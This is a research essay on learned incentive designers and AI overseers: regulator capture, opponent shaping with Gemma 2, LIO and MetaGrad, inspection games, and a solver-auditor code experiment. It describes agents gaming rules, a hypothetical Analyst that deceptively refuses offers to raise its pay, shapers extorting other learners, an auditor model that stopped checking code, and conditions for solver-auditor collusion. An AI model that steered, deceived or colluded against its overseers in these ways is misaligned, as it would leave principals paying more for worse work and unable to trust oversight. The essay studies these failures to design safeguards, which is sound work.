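The workers and firms in these simulations gamed rules, but none of the results shows that they captured an overseer. The clearest case is He's fixed machine-readable rules, under which 41% of firms ended up just inside the limit. The regulator never changed a rule, so firms had no decisions to influence. Harm fell when a learning regulator took over. Nothing in the results suggests that this regulator favoured firms, although a regulator could favour them a little and still improve on fixed rules.

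The agents also had nothing to offer their overseers. The tax planner's reward was social welfare, and Itkin's regulator received more reward only when fewer agents were radical or it used less force. He left lobbying out of his model. These experiments therefore cannot show whether agents would learn to bribe an overseer.

Agents could still steer an overseer without paying it, for example in the AI Economist. Its planner sees each worker's income from the previous year before setting new rates, and workers learn to maximise their utility over all ten years. A worker might therefore earn little in one year either to take advantage of that year's brackets, which is rule gaming, or to make the planner set lower rates the next year, which is influence over the overseer.

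One could test whether the workers were exploiting the tax schedule or influencing the planner by setting all ten years' tax rates in advance and letting the workers retrain. If their incomes still alternated and they saved as much tax, they were exploiting the schedule. Any saving that disappeared would have come from their influence on the planner. This applies Clark's test for telling trust from capture to a tax planner.

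Agents could also game the Saez formula. In the 2020 experiments, Zheng and colleagues estimated the formula's elasticity from the workers' recent incomes and tax rates. Suppose $G = 0.5$ and $a = 1$. With a true elasticity of 0.87, the formula sets a rate of about 36%. If high earners cut their work so sharply after every tax rise that the estimate climbed to 3, the rate would fall to 14%. A planner works as intended when it lowers taxes because people really would work less. It would be captured if the high earners were exaggerating how they would respond to a permanent tax, and the low rate left society worse off.

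An experiment on capture has to compare agents that can learn to influence the overseer with agents that cannot. For example, the overseer could be a regulator that is trained on the sum of harm, audit costs and visible crowding, and that chooses between frequent and rare audits.

| Firms | Audits | Harm | Audit costs | Crowding | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore their effect on the regulator | Frequent | 20 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
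| Ignore their effect on the regulator | Rare | 30 | 5 | 10 | 45 |
| Have learned to influence it | Frequent | 20 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Have learned to influence it | Rare | 30 | 5 | 0 | 35 |

With the first set of firms, the regulator learns to audit frequently. The second set stops crowding the limit whenever audits are rare, so the regulator learns to audit rarely, even though consumers suffer more harm. If the regulator kept auditing rarely over many rounds of training and the firms profited, that would be capture without any side payment. Stigler's free-rider problem would protect the regulator from firms that learn alone, because one firm in 80 barely changes the crowding the regulator observes. Firms that share a policy, or copy one another as He's firms do, could overcome that problem more easily.

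## Incentive designers that learn, and agents that teach them the wrong lesson

The AI Economist's planner learned by trying tax rates and observing the welfare that followed. Some overseers also calculate how a change in rewards will alter what the agents learn. This can help them find useful rewards that trial and error misses. But the calculation assumes that agents learn in a particular way, and an agent that behaves differently may raise its own later rewards.

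### Calculating what a reward will teach

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced LIO, a method meant to help self-interested agents cooperate. Each agent has an ordinary policy and a separate incentive function, a neural network that takes the other agents' actions as input and outputs a reward for each of those agents.

Their simplest test is a game called Escape Room. An agent earns 10 by leaving through a door, but the door opens only if enough other agents pull a lever, and each agent that pulls it loses 1. With two agents, one of which must pull the lever, the best possible total is $10 - 1 = 9$. Agents that learn only from their own rewards never reach this total, because an agent gains nothing by pulling the lever.

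One agent could solve the problem by rewarding the other for pulling. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning have trouble learning to do this, because a reward changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient's next training updates. Within the current episode, giving a reward lowers the giver's own return and brings it no benefit.

LIO instead follows the payment through the recipient's learning. Recipient $j$ first updates its policy in the usual way:

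$$\hat\theta^j = \theta^j + \beta \sum_t \nabla_{\theta^j} \log \pi^j(a^j_t \mid o^j_t)\; G^j_t(\eta).$$

$\theta^j$ are the adjustable numbers in the recipient's policy $\pi^j$, $\hat\theta^j$ are the same numbers after the update, and $\beta$ is the size of the update. The recipient took action $a^j_t$ after observing $o^j_t$. $G^j_t(\eta)$ is the discounted total of the rewards the recipient received from time step $t$ onwards, including incentives, so it depends on $\eta$, the numbers in the designer's incentive function.

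The updated agents then play a new episode. The designer measures $J$, its own return from the game, and adjusts its incentives:

$$\eta \leftarrow \eta + \kappa\left[\sum_j \left(\nabla_\eta \hat\theta^j\right)^{\top} \nabla_{\hat\theta^j} J \;-\; \alpha \nabla_\eta L\right].$$

The factor $\nabla_\eta \hat\theta^j$ measures how a small change in the incentives would have affected recipient $j$'s update, and $\nabla_{\hat\theta^j} J$ measures how a change in that recipient's policy would affect the designer's return. The symbol $\top$ rearranges the first factor so that the two can be multiplied. $L$ is the total amount of incentives given, $\alpha$ sets how heavily that total counts against the designer, and $\kappa$ is the designer's step size.

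Suppose the other agent pulls the lever in 10% of episodes, and raising the bonus by 1 would have increased that rate by 2 percentage points after the agent's next update. The designer earns 10 whenever the door opens, so the increase is worth 0.2 per episode on average. With $\alpha = 1$, the higher bonus costs 0.1 per episode on average, since the designer pays it in a tenth of episodes. The designer therefore raises the bonus.

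Over 20 runs, LIO agents came close to the best possible totals, which were 9 with two agents and 8 with three agents and two lever-pullers. Ordinary learners ended with negative totals. Learners that could reward each other but did not calculate the effect of doing so solved the game in only some runs. LIO normally has access to the recipients' policies and learning rule, but a version that estimated the other agents' policies from their behaviour also succeeded, though more slowly.

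A learned incentive function can get worse after it has successfully changed another agent's behavior. In Cleanup, a game in which some agents must clear a river so that apples grow, one agent learned to pay another for clearing waste, but not for firing its cleaning beam and missing. Late in training, it started paying for misses too. Yang and colleagues suggest that the paying agent had "forgotten" the difference because its partner had stopped missing. A partner that later discovered this could earn the payment without cleaning anything, which would be rule gaming.

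### One designer for everyone

LIO agents reward each other. In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) had a central designer reward the agents instead, which is closer to an overseer's role. Their method, MetaGrad, uses nearly the same update as LIO, but the designer maximizes social welfare rather than its own return. The agents are ordinary learners that cannot give rewards.

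In Escape Room with five agents, two must pull levers so that the other three can earn 10 each. The pullers lose a total of 2 and need incentives totaling slightly more than 2, so the maximum after subtracting both from 30 is about 26. MetaGrad reached that maximum, as well as the maximum of about 40 with ten agents and five pullers. A designer trained by ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded in one run of eight, and that run used the same random seed that was used to search for its settings.

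MetaGrad also set taxes in the AI Economist's building economy. It produced more welfare than either an ordinary reinforcement-learning planner or the US federal tax schedule, without the staged training that the original planner needed. With staged training, MetaGrad again did better than the ordinary planner, but welfare dropped abruptly in one of its four runs.

In one of these runs, MetaGrad had found taxes by episode 1,300 that made incomes almost equal, and measured welfare peaked. Production then fell, reaching its lowest point near episode 8,900, and recovered after MetaGrad changed the taxes. MetaGrad calculates the effect of a single policy update, so, like the original planner, it can miss a response that takes many updates to appear.

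*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a 2026 guide to the links between game theory and reinforcement learning, defines a rule as incentive compatible if an agent gains nothing by misreporting. Yang and colleagues set this property aside because, they argue, everyone knows the payoffs in many simulations, and an agent whose reward keeps changing with the incentives has no fixed private preference to report. That is reasonable for the agents they trained, but an agent whose payoffs are public may still be able to hide how it will respond to a future offer, which is what the designer is trying to learn.

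### Steering the learner on the other side

If later incentives depend on how agents behave now, an agent that can predict the designer's updates can choose its behaviour partly to influence them. Influencing how another learner learns is called opponent shaping.

LIO would need little change to teach an overseen agent to reward its overseer for lenient decisions. The same update would do this if the agent had an incentive function and could add to the overseer's reward. The 2020 experiments did not include this case, but a related one had a one-sided result. When Yang and colleagues paired one LIO agent with an ordinary learner in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the LIO agent rewarded the other for cooperating and itself defected. They leave open how to stop agents from using incentives to exploit each other.

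Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, describe how the field developed. Its best-known early method is LOLA, short for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018. An ordinary learner improves $J^i(\theta^i, \theta^j)$, its return given both agents' present policies. A LOLA agent improves

$$J^i(\theta^i,\; \theta^j + \Delta\theta^j),$$

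where $\Delta\theta^j$ is the update its opponent is about to make, which depends in part on what the LOLA agent does. Two LOLA agents can learn tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where ordinary learners end up defecting. But LOLA has to know the opponent's learning rule, its estimates are noisy, and it considers only the next update.

Later methods removed these restrictions. M-FOS (2022) treats a series of the opponent's updates as one long game and rewards the shaping agent for its total score over the series, so the agent can learn by trial and error which behaviour shifts the opponent's learning in its favour. SHAPER (2024) does this with a single neural network whose memory carries over from one episode to the next.

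Another method, Advantage Alignment, reduces shaping to an extra term in an ordinary training signal. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the signal for agent $i$ as

$$A^*_{i,t} = A_{i,t} + \lambda\gamma \sum_{j \ne i}\left(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A_{i,k}\right)A_{j,t}.$$

$A_{i,t}$ is the advantage of the action at step $t$, meaning how much better it turned out for agent $i$ than expected. $A_{j,t}$ is the same for agent $j$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the shaping. The extra term is positive if recent steps have gone well for agent $i$ and its current action helps agent $j$, or if they have gone badly and its current action hurts agent $j$. A worker trained this way against its manager would learn to help the manager after generous scores and harm it after harsh ones. Help that raised the manager's own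 reward would be a side payment.

Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted shaping to language models. They trained two copies of Gemma 2, a small Google model with 2 billion parameters, to play simple two-player games. One copy, the ordinary learner, updated its weights after each 20-round episode. The other, the shaper, updated only after five episodes, so its training signal included the results of several of its opponent's updates. The shaper's prompt also contained running totals of past outcomes. The table gives average rewards per round after training.

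| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper cut its cooperation sharply at first, held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and then slowly withdrew the rest. The opponent ended up with a tenth of what it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. Giving an ordinary learner a summary of past play was not enough to produce this result. In the stag hunt, where both players do best by cooperating, shaping helped both.

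These results show that one language model can steer another's training through its actions alone, but not that it can steer an overseer. The experiments used one small model and games with two moves each. They also didn't include conversation, and adding it might make shaping easier or harder.

Freezing an overseer's weights does not remove the problem if the overseer still adapts to what it sees during a conversation. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google, 2026) trained an agent against many fixed strategies in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. The agent learned to identify the strategy it faced and respond well within the same game. The researchers then froze its weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one by making cooperation its best response while taking the larger share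 of the reward.

When two such extortionists trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. Weis and colleagues see this as a promising route to cooperative AI. But cooperation between a worker and its overseer means that both earn high rewards, which benefits the principal only if those rewards reflect the principal's interests.

### When refusing an offer pays

An agent can sometimes steer a designer by turning down offers. Suppose the AI manager from the sales-data example offers the Analyst 3 points to run an extra check on its results. The check takes 2 points' worth of effort, so an honest Analyst accepts and gains 1 point a round. A deceptive Analyst refuses for five rounds, and the manager concludes that the check must take about 4 points' worth of effort and raises its offer to 5. The Analyst then accepts and gains 3 points a round.

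| | Honest Analyst | Analyst that refuses for five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 7 rounds in all | 7 | $2 \times 3 = 6$ |
| 10 rounds in all | 10 | $5 \times 3 = 15$ |

If an agent gains $h$ a round by honesty and $g$ a round after $k$ refusals, refusing pays when the number of rounds $T$ satisfies

$$T > \frac{kg}{g-h},$$

which here is 7.5. Over ten rounds, the company pays the deceptive Analyst 25 points for five checks, compared with 30 points for ten checks from an honest one.

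The Analyst also has to give enough weight to later rounds. If the job continues indefinitely and training uses a discount factor $\gamma$, refusing yields a higher return than accepting only if $3\gamma^5 > 1$, or $\gamma$ is above about 0.80. If training rewards each round separately, the Analyst learns to accept, because accepting earns 1 and refusing earns nothing.

Even a far-sighted learner has to discover the strategy. An Analyst that starts out refusing half of all offers at random has a 1 in 32 chance of refusing the first five, but the chance falls to 1 in 100,000 if it refuses only a tenth of offers. The strategy would be easier to discover if the manager raised its offer a little after each refusal, since even one refusal would then help. A language model might also think of the strategy without trial and error, as people do when they haggle.

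Refusal works only on a designer that treats it as a sign of high cost. LIO's designer might not respond at all, because its equations include the bonus for an action only when the recipient takes that action. Yang and colleagues made all agents keep trying actions at random, partly so that the designer could discover what its incentives did. This would also make it harder for an agent to keep refusing.

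As with other forms of steering, closer monitoring would not expose the Analyst. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) distinguishes hidden actions, which a principal can address with monitoring or rewards for outcomes, from hidden types, which call for better screening. It presents strategic underperformance by language models as a natural result of hidden information. The Analyst's hidden type is the amount of resources it needs to run the check. The company could measure this itself, for example by running the check on another copy of the model and recording the computing time.

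### Designers that estimate what agents want

Many incentive designers estimate agents' private costs from their choices. Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design*, have a planner alternate between trial incentives, which reveal preferences, and the incentives that look best on its current estimates. They prove that the estimation error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ rounds. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) applies a similar idea to settings where agents' present actions also change their future costs.

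Vasileiou and colleagues assume that agents don't anticipate what the planner will do. In each round, every agent settles on its best response to the current incentives and to the other agents. An agent that refuses a profitable offer to get a better one breaks this assumption, and it would gain the most by refusing the trial incentives.

*The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (Araldo, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) examines when people gain from such pretence. A regulator offers travellers a subsidy for choosing a greener option, such as cycling, and gives more to people who seem to need more persuading. It sorts each traveller into one of a few profiles based on their past choices. A keen cyclist might therefore pretend to prefer driving to get a larger subsidy.

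Earlier research often let agents simply report a false profile and collect the larger payment. Here the cyclist has to act the part by driving more often than it would like. Araldo and colleagues split the advantage of pretending in round $t$ into a gain from larger subsidies and a cost from worse choices. They prove that the gain is at most

$$R\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(t-1)\,I},$$

where $R$ is the difference in value to the cyclist, while pretending, between the largest subsidy and the one for honest cyclists. $I$ measures how much a single choice can reveal about which of the two profiles the traveller is following. If pretending always costs at least $C$ a round, it cannot pay in any round that satisfies

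$$t < 1 + \frac{2}{I}\left(\frac{C}{R}\right)^2.$$

With $R = 1$, $C = 0.2$ and $I = 0.01$, the cyclist cannot gain by pretending in the first eight rounds, but might afterward. If each choice revealed four times as much, that guarantee would cover only the first two rounds. Araldo and colleagues conclude that a regulator can benefit from being unsure who is who, because a false profile takes longer to establish.

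That benefit is uncertain, because an agent also gives up less to imitate a similar profile. If the two profiles' chances of cycling differ by half as much, $I$ falls to about a quarter. But $C$ halves, so $C^2$ also falls to a quarter and the guarantee hardly changes. The guarantee gets longer only if the subsidies for the two profiles also move closer together.

In simulations based on travel choices in London, the subsidies for the three profiles were £0, £0.10 and £0.90. Agents did better by being honest when the regulator had to learn each profile, but better by pretending when the regulator accepted a false profile immediately.

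Araldo and colleagues assume that each traveller picks a single profile, true or false, and follows it in every round. They rule out long-term planning as unrealistic for people, but an AI agent trained over many rounds might well plan. Unlike their travellers, the deceptive Analyst drops the pretence as soon as the offer rises. Its acceptances at 5 points do not reveal the deception, since an Analyst with a true cost of 4 would accept that offer too. The manager would have to try a lower offer again to find out.

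### Guarantees against agents that plan ahead

Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, allow for much more foresight. In their game, a leader repeatedly sets an incentive for a follower whose preferences depend on one private number, its type. The follower knows exactly how the leader learns and plans over all $T$ rounds. In each round it can depart by an amount $m_t$ from the action that is best for it at that moment. Its cost in that round is

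$$D m_t^2 + q(z_t - z^*)^2 + \text{a constant},$$

where $z_t$ is the leader's estimate of the type, $z^*$ is the estimate the follower would like the leader to hold, and $D$ and $q$ are positive numbers fixed by the game. The follower gives up something now to move later estimates towards $z^*$. Unless the true type is zero, $z^*$ always differs from it, so the follower has a reason to mislead.

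What limits the follower is a budget $C_T$ on the expected total of $D m_t^2$ over the game. The leader's regret is how much more it loses in total than a leader that knew the type from the start. Güçlü and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the lowest regret any learning rule can achieve grows in proportion to

$$\max\{\log T,\; \min\{C_T, T\}\}.$$

With a fixed budget, regret grows only as the logarithm of the number of rounds $T$, so the average loss per round approaches zero. If the budget grows in proportion to $T$, the leader keeps losing a roughly constant amount per round, however long it learns. These results hold even if the follower is only approximately rational.

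A simple rule achieves this rate without knowing the budget. The leader averages all its past observations, after correcting for the effect of its own incentives, and keeps the estimate within the possible range. Five misleading observations then make up 5% of the evidence after 100 rounds and 0.5% after 1,000. The manager in the refusal example does much worse because it fixes the price permanently after five refusals, and so pays 2 points too much in every later round.

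Manipulation can help a leader that learns badly. Güçlü and colleagues give an example in which the leader uses only its latest observation and estimates a true type of 1 as about 0.46 on average. The follower would prefer an estimate of 3. With a very small manipulation budget, the follower moves the average estimate closer to the truth, to 0.48, and the leader's average regret falls by about 0.3%. With a budget about 33 times as large, regret is roughly 6% higher than with no manipulation. The small budget helps because it offsets part of an error that a better learning rule would not make, so the example is not a reason to tolerate manipulation.

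The budget is harder to justify outside the model. A company could impose one by replacing any worker that turns down too many reasonable offers. But it would need some idea of which offers were reasonable, and the worker's refusals are meant to hide that.

*Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) relies on the agent's impatience instead of a budget. The agent plans ahead but discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ below 1. It knows everything about the game, including the principal's algorithm, and can lie about its type in each round. The principal sees only the agent's reports, the outcomes and its own rewards.

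The principal's defence is to wait. If it does not use what it learns in one round until more than $\ell$ rounds later, a lie pays off only in the distant future. The most that the agent will give up in the current round to influence later ones is

$$\frac{2B\gamma^{\ell}}{1-\gamma},$$

where $B$ is the largest possible reward in a round. With a long enough delay, the agent behaves almost as if it had no foresight. The principal fills the wait by repeating its previous rule or using a neutral one. Wu and colleagues prove that its total regret then grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

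The same defence works against the Analyst. Suppose the manager acts on the five refusals only after $\ell$ more rounds, and ignores the fact that the Analyst accepts the old offer in the meantime. If the job continues indefinitely, refusing pays only when

$$2\gamma^{\ell+5} > 1-\gamma^5.$$

A delay of 11 rounds is enough to make honesty the better choice when $\gamma = 0.9$, but it takes 365 rounds when $\gamma = 0.99$. An agent that does not discount will wait as long as necessary, provided enough rounds remain after the delay.

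A slow overseer can also let misconduct build up, as Itkin's delayed regulator did. Delay is therefore better suited to decisions about how much to reward an agent than to decisions about whether to stop something harmful.

Wu and colleagues' principal does not know the agent's discount factor, but a company that trains its own workers chooses it. The company can also end each training episode before the designer next changes the incentives. Training would then never reward a worker for refusing an offer to get a better one later. This protection fails if the designer adapts within an episode, as the frozen agent in Weis and colleagues' experiment did, or if a language-model worker plans ahead because its prompt tells it to maximise its long-run earnings.

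### The missing experiment

A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that trains agents with a direct way to influence a learned incentive designer. The shaping papers train agents to steer other players, while the incentive design papers mostly train designers against agents that do not try to steer them. The guarantees against deception are mathematical results about simplified games, one of them accompanied by a simulation.

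*Managing multiple agents by automatically adjusting incentives* (Akatsuka, Teramoto and Courville, 2024) describes a system that would suit such an experiment. Three simulated factories buy parts from either a cheap supplier with limited capacity or a more expensive one with ample capacity. If they all choose the cheap supplier, deliveries run late. A manager that learns subsidizes the factories' orders, and its reward is the sum of their rewards minus the subsidies it pays. With the manager, the factories bought more parts from the expensive supplier, and their average score rose from 0.505 to 0.625. The manager's score, after subsidies, rose from 0.505 to 0.610.

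The manager sees each factory's last order before it sets the next subsidy, so a factory might learn to keep buying from the cheap supplier until the manager offers more for switching. Akatsuka and colleagues acknowledge that cleverer agents may "try to exploit the manager", but they tested only ordinary learners.

One could train the factories in different ways with the same kind of manager. In the first version, each factory's training would count rewards from many rounds of the manager's learning. The second would count only the reward from the current order, so no factory could profit from changing a later subsidy. A third could add the direct channel to the first version, for example by letting factories send the manager messages about their costs or add to its reward. If subsidies were higher in the first and third versions than in the second, but deliveries were no more punctual, that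 would suggest the factories had learned to influence the manager. To test whether the effect lasted, one could then freeze each manager and give it new factories that respond honestly, which a captured manager would continue to overpay.

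## A solver and an auditor trained against each other

An incentive designer such as the factories' manager decides how much to reward the agents it oversees. Many AI overseers must also decide whether to check a piece of work at all, because checking takes time and computing power. Agarwal and colleagues at Princeton University built a game around that decision. A solver answers questions, an auditor decides whether to check each answer, and an outer controller sets both their rewards on the principal's behalf.

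In the simplest version, the solver either behaves well or misbehaves, for example by giving a persuasive answer that is wrong. A check always reveals which it did. Six numbers define the game:

- $r_A$ is the solver's reward when its answer passes a check or when the auditor does not check it.
- $r_M$ is the solver's reward, usually negative, when a check exposes misbehaviour.
- $\Omega$ is the extra that the solver gains by misbehaving, whether or not the auditor checks. Earlier training can create such a gain, since human raters may prefer a plausible wrong answer to an admission of doubt.
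- $r_{\text{catch}}$ is the auditor's reward for exposing misbehaviour.
- $r_{\text{fp}}$ is what the auditor loses by checking a good answer, a false positive.
- $r_{\text{audit}}$ is the cost of any check.

### Why harsher penalties buy less checking

Let $p$ be the chance that the solver behaves well and $a$ the chance that the auditor checks. A solver that behaves well always receives $r_A$. A solver that misbehaves receives

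$$r_A + \Omega - a(r_A - r_M)$$

on average. The two are equal when

$$a^* = \frac{\Omega}{r_A - r_M}.$$

The auditor receives nothing if it does not check. If it checks, it expects

$$(1-p)\,r_{\text{catch}} - p\,r_{\text{fp}} - r_{\text{audit}},$$

which is zero when

$$p^* = \frac{r_{\text{catch}} - r_{\text{audit}}}{r_{\text{catch}} + r_{\text{fp}}}.$$

If the auditor checked more often than $a^*$, the solver would always behave well, and the auditor would then do better to stop checking. If it checked less often, the solver would always misbehave, and checking would be worthwhile again. The pair $a^*$ and $p^*$ is the only combination of probabilities at which neither side gains by changing its own, which game theorists call a mixed equilibrium.

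Suppose $r_A = 1$, $r_M = -1$, $\Omega = 0.5$, $r_{\text{catch}} = 1$, $r_{\text{audit}} = 0.1$ and $r_{\text{fp}} = 0.5$. Then $p^* = 0.9/1.5 = 0.6$ and $a^* = 0.5/2 = 0.25$. The principal now tries to improve the solver's conduct by lowering $r_M$ to −3.

| | $r_M = -1$ | $r_M = -3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor checks | 25% | 12.5% |
| Solver behaves well | 60% | 60% |
| Misbehaviour that the auditor does not check | 30% of answers | 35% of answers |

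The harsher penalty works at first. With a quarter of answers still checked, misbehaviour brings the solver an average penalty of 1 and a gain of only 0.5, so the solver behaves well more often. If it does so 80% of the time, a check earns the auditor an average of $0.2 - 0.4 - 0.1 = -0.3$, and the auditor checks less. Once the auditor checks fewer than one answer in eight, the solver again gains more from misbehaving than it loses in penalties on average. The rate of good conduct has to be just low enough to make checking worthwhile for the auditor, and that rate does not depend on the solver's penalty. The principal ends up with the same conduct, less checking and more undetected misbehaviour.

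To improve the solver's behaviour, the principal has to change the auditor's rewards. Doubling $r_{\text{catch}}$ to 2 raises the solver's rate of good behaviour to $1.9/2.5 = 76\%$, while the auditor still checks 25% of answers. Becker's condition for deterrence does not include this effect because it assumes a fixed chance of detection.

### Who moves first

Agarwal and colleagues do not present the formula as new. Game theorists have studied such "inspection games" since the 1960s, and Tsebelis applied one to criminals and the police in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990).

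The paradox depends on neither side being able to commit to a strategy. If the auditor announces that it will check 26% of answers and always does so, the solver's best response is to behave well every time. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls this leadership. With leadership, harsher penalties work as Becker expected. At $r_M = -3$, the auditor can deter all misbehaviour by checking 13% of answers.

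But an auditor trained on its own reward would not keep the promise. Each check of a good answer lowers its reward by 0.6, so checking none of them instead of 26% would raise its reward by about 0.16 per answer. In *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, Andreozzi (2010) modelled one far-sighted inspector facing many short-sighted offenders and found that it did as well as if it could commit. That result offers little help if developers train an auditor on one answer at a time.

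Who moves first also changes the effect of rewarding the overseer. Economists have found that when the inspector moves first, a larger incentive to enforce the law can increase violations. Suppose some questions tempt the solver more than others, so that the share of misbehaviour falls steadily from 100% with no checking to zero with full checking. The auditor earns 1 per catch, loses 0.1 per check, and loses 0.5 for every case of misbehaviour, caught or not. If it commits first, its best plan is to check 70% of answers, which leaves 30% misbehaviour. If the reward per catch doubles, its best plan is to check only 60%, and misbehaviour rises to 40%. The auditor checks less because deterrence leaves it fewer cases to catch, and each catch is now worth more. When neither side could commit, doubling the same reward reduced misbehaviour.

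Experiments with people support only part of the theory. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009), 196 people played a game in which some could steal from each other and others could pay to inspect them. When the penalty for theft rose from 6 points to 25, theory predicted that inspection would fall from 83% to 20% while theft stayed at 50%. Inspection fell by less than predicted, and theft also fell. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) tested the effect of larger rewards for inspectors with 200 people. The larger rewards reduced theft, as the theory predicts, but they also increased inspection, which the theory predicts should stay the same.

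People respond to their own rewards more directly than the equilibrium predicts, and trained models may do the same. Agarwal and colleagues therefore judge their method by how trained models behave rather than by the formula.

### Rewards that change during training

Another reason not to rely on the formula is that learning systems often circle a mixed equilibrium without settling there. The principal would also prefer a different outcome, in which the solver behaves well and the auditor rarely needs to check. This outcome cannot be an equilibrium as long as the solver gains anything from misbehaving. Agarwal and colleagues try to keep the two models near this outcome by changing the rewards as they learn.

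The experiment used programming problems, with the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B as both solver and auditor. The solver writes a program or abstains. The auditor reads the program and either writes one test that should expose a bug or abstains. The benchmark's own tests then show whether the program was correct.

The principal's values are separate from either model's reward. To the principal, a correct program that the auditor leaves alone is worth 1, an error that the auditor catches 0.5, an abstention 0.1, a false alarm −0.3, and an error that the auditor misses −1. The controller chooses among eight reward profiles, some of which penalize errors more, while others give more reward for abstentions or catches. It keeps a running estimate of the value that followed each profile, giving less weight to older results. To choose, it draws a random score around each estimate, with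 a wider spread for profiles it has tried less recently, and picks the profile with the highest score.

Training ran for 80 outer iterations. In each, the solver trained for 75 steps against a fixed auditor, and then the auditor trained for 75 steps against the updated solver. The agents needed time to adapt, as in the AI Economist. In a separate comparison, 40 longer iterations gave better results than 160 shorter ones.

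Agarwal and colleagues measured hallucination as the share of all samples in which the solver submitted a faulty program. On 200 held-out problems, that rate fell from 0.619 to 0.286 with the adaptive controller. It ended at 0.608 with a fixed reward of 0 or 1 for each outcome, 0.598 with the default profile throughout, and 0.622 when the solver trained alone. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the gap could be luck, although the other three setups all ended close to the starting rate.

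The solver improved partly by abstaining more, which is an easy way to avoid errors. In a separate run, a solver that trained alone and earned 0.1 for each abstention learned to abstain on 97.5% of problems. The adaptive controller's solver was more selective. When the researchers forced it to answer every problem, it failed on 86% of the problems it would have skipped, compared with 58% of all problems.

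On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a harder set of programming-contest tasks, the hallucination rate was 0.5675 with the adaptive controller and 0.8400 with the fixed 0-or-1 reward. But the adaptive system solved fewer problems and scored lower on the principal's values, because it often abstained. Under those values, submitting a faulty program is better than abstaining if the auditor catches more than 73% of faulty programs. A principal that disliked this result would have to change either the value table or how readily the solver attempts problems.

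It is also unclear how much the controller's choices mattered. By the end, its estimates for the eight profiles ranged from 0.260 to 0.278, and it had used each profile between 8 and 11 times. None of the baselines switched profiles at random, so the gain could have come as much from variety in the rewards as from picking good ones.

Training the auditor raised scores less than training the solver did. Agarwal and colleagues paired solvers and auditors from different stages of the same run and scored each pair on the principal's values. The average score rose from 0.049 with the earliest solver to 0.242 with the last. With the earliest auditor, the average was 0.043. It rose to 0.197 with the auditor from about a quarter of the way through training, then fell to 0.173.

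### An auditor that stopped checking

The run with fixed default rewards shows most clearly how oversight can lapse. At iteration 46, the auditor declined to write a test for 99.7% of the programs it saw. The principal's value stayed negative throughout because the auditor let nearly every faulty program through unchallenged.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the solver becoming more competent, so that checking no longer raised the auditor's reward. That can be only part of the explanation, since the solver was still submitting faulty programs in about 60% of held-out samples when training ended. The default rewards would discourage an unskilled auditor from testing even when errors are common. The auditor loses nothing by staying silent about a faulty program and earns 0.05 by staying silent about a correct one. It loses 1 if its test wrongly fails a correct program and 0.15 if its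 test misses a bug.

Suppose half the programs are correct, and the auditor's tests catch 30% of the faulty ones but wrongly fail 40% of the correct ones. Writing a test then earns

$$0.5\,(0.3 \times 1 - 0.7 \times 0.15) - 0.5 \times 0.4 \approx -0.10,$$

while silence earns 0.025. Training favours silence.

The auditor's own rewards were enough to make it stop, so it was not captured under the definition used for the sales-data manager. The solver had no way to bribe the auditor, and nothing suggests that the solver misled it. A company that saw only a falling number of reported bugs could easily conclude, wrongly, that the code had improved.

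Agarwal and colleagues name collusion between solver and auditor as a risk but do not test for it. Their reward profiles still show where a side payment could benefit both, which is where the condition from Laffont and Tirole's model, $r \ge kD$, fails. Here $D$ is what the solver loses when the auditor catches a faulty program instead of staying silent, and $r$ is what the auditor gains by catching it. The table assumes that favours pass between them without loss, so $k = 1$.

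| Reward profile | $D$ | $r$ | Could a side payment benefit both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default, and two versions kinder to abstention | 1.10 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Harsher on a solver whose error the auditor catches | 1.60 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Harsher on false alarms | 1.10 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Softer on a solver whose error the auditor catches | 0.75 | 1.00 | No |
| More generous to catches | 1.10 | 1.90 | No |
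| Harsher on errors that slip through | 0.45 | 1.35 | No |

Five of the eight profiles fail the condition. Raising the solver's penalty makes matters worse, as a larger fine did in the factory example. These failures did no harm in the experiment because the two models had no channel for favours. If developers trained one shared network on the sum of both rewards, silence about a faulty program would earn 0.1 more than reporting it under the default profile, even without a channel.

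### Keeping the auditor at work

Agarwal and colleagues propose a safeguard they have not yet tried. An outside judge, such as a person or a debate between models, reviews every answer the auditor flags and a random share of the rest. Neither model knows which unflagged answers the judge will review, just as auditors in Gujarat did not know which readings the engineering colleges would repeat. If the judge finds an error that the auditor let through, both models can lose reward.

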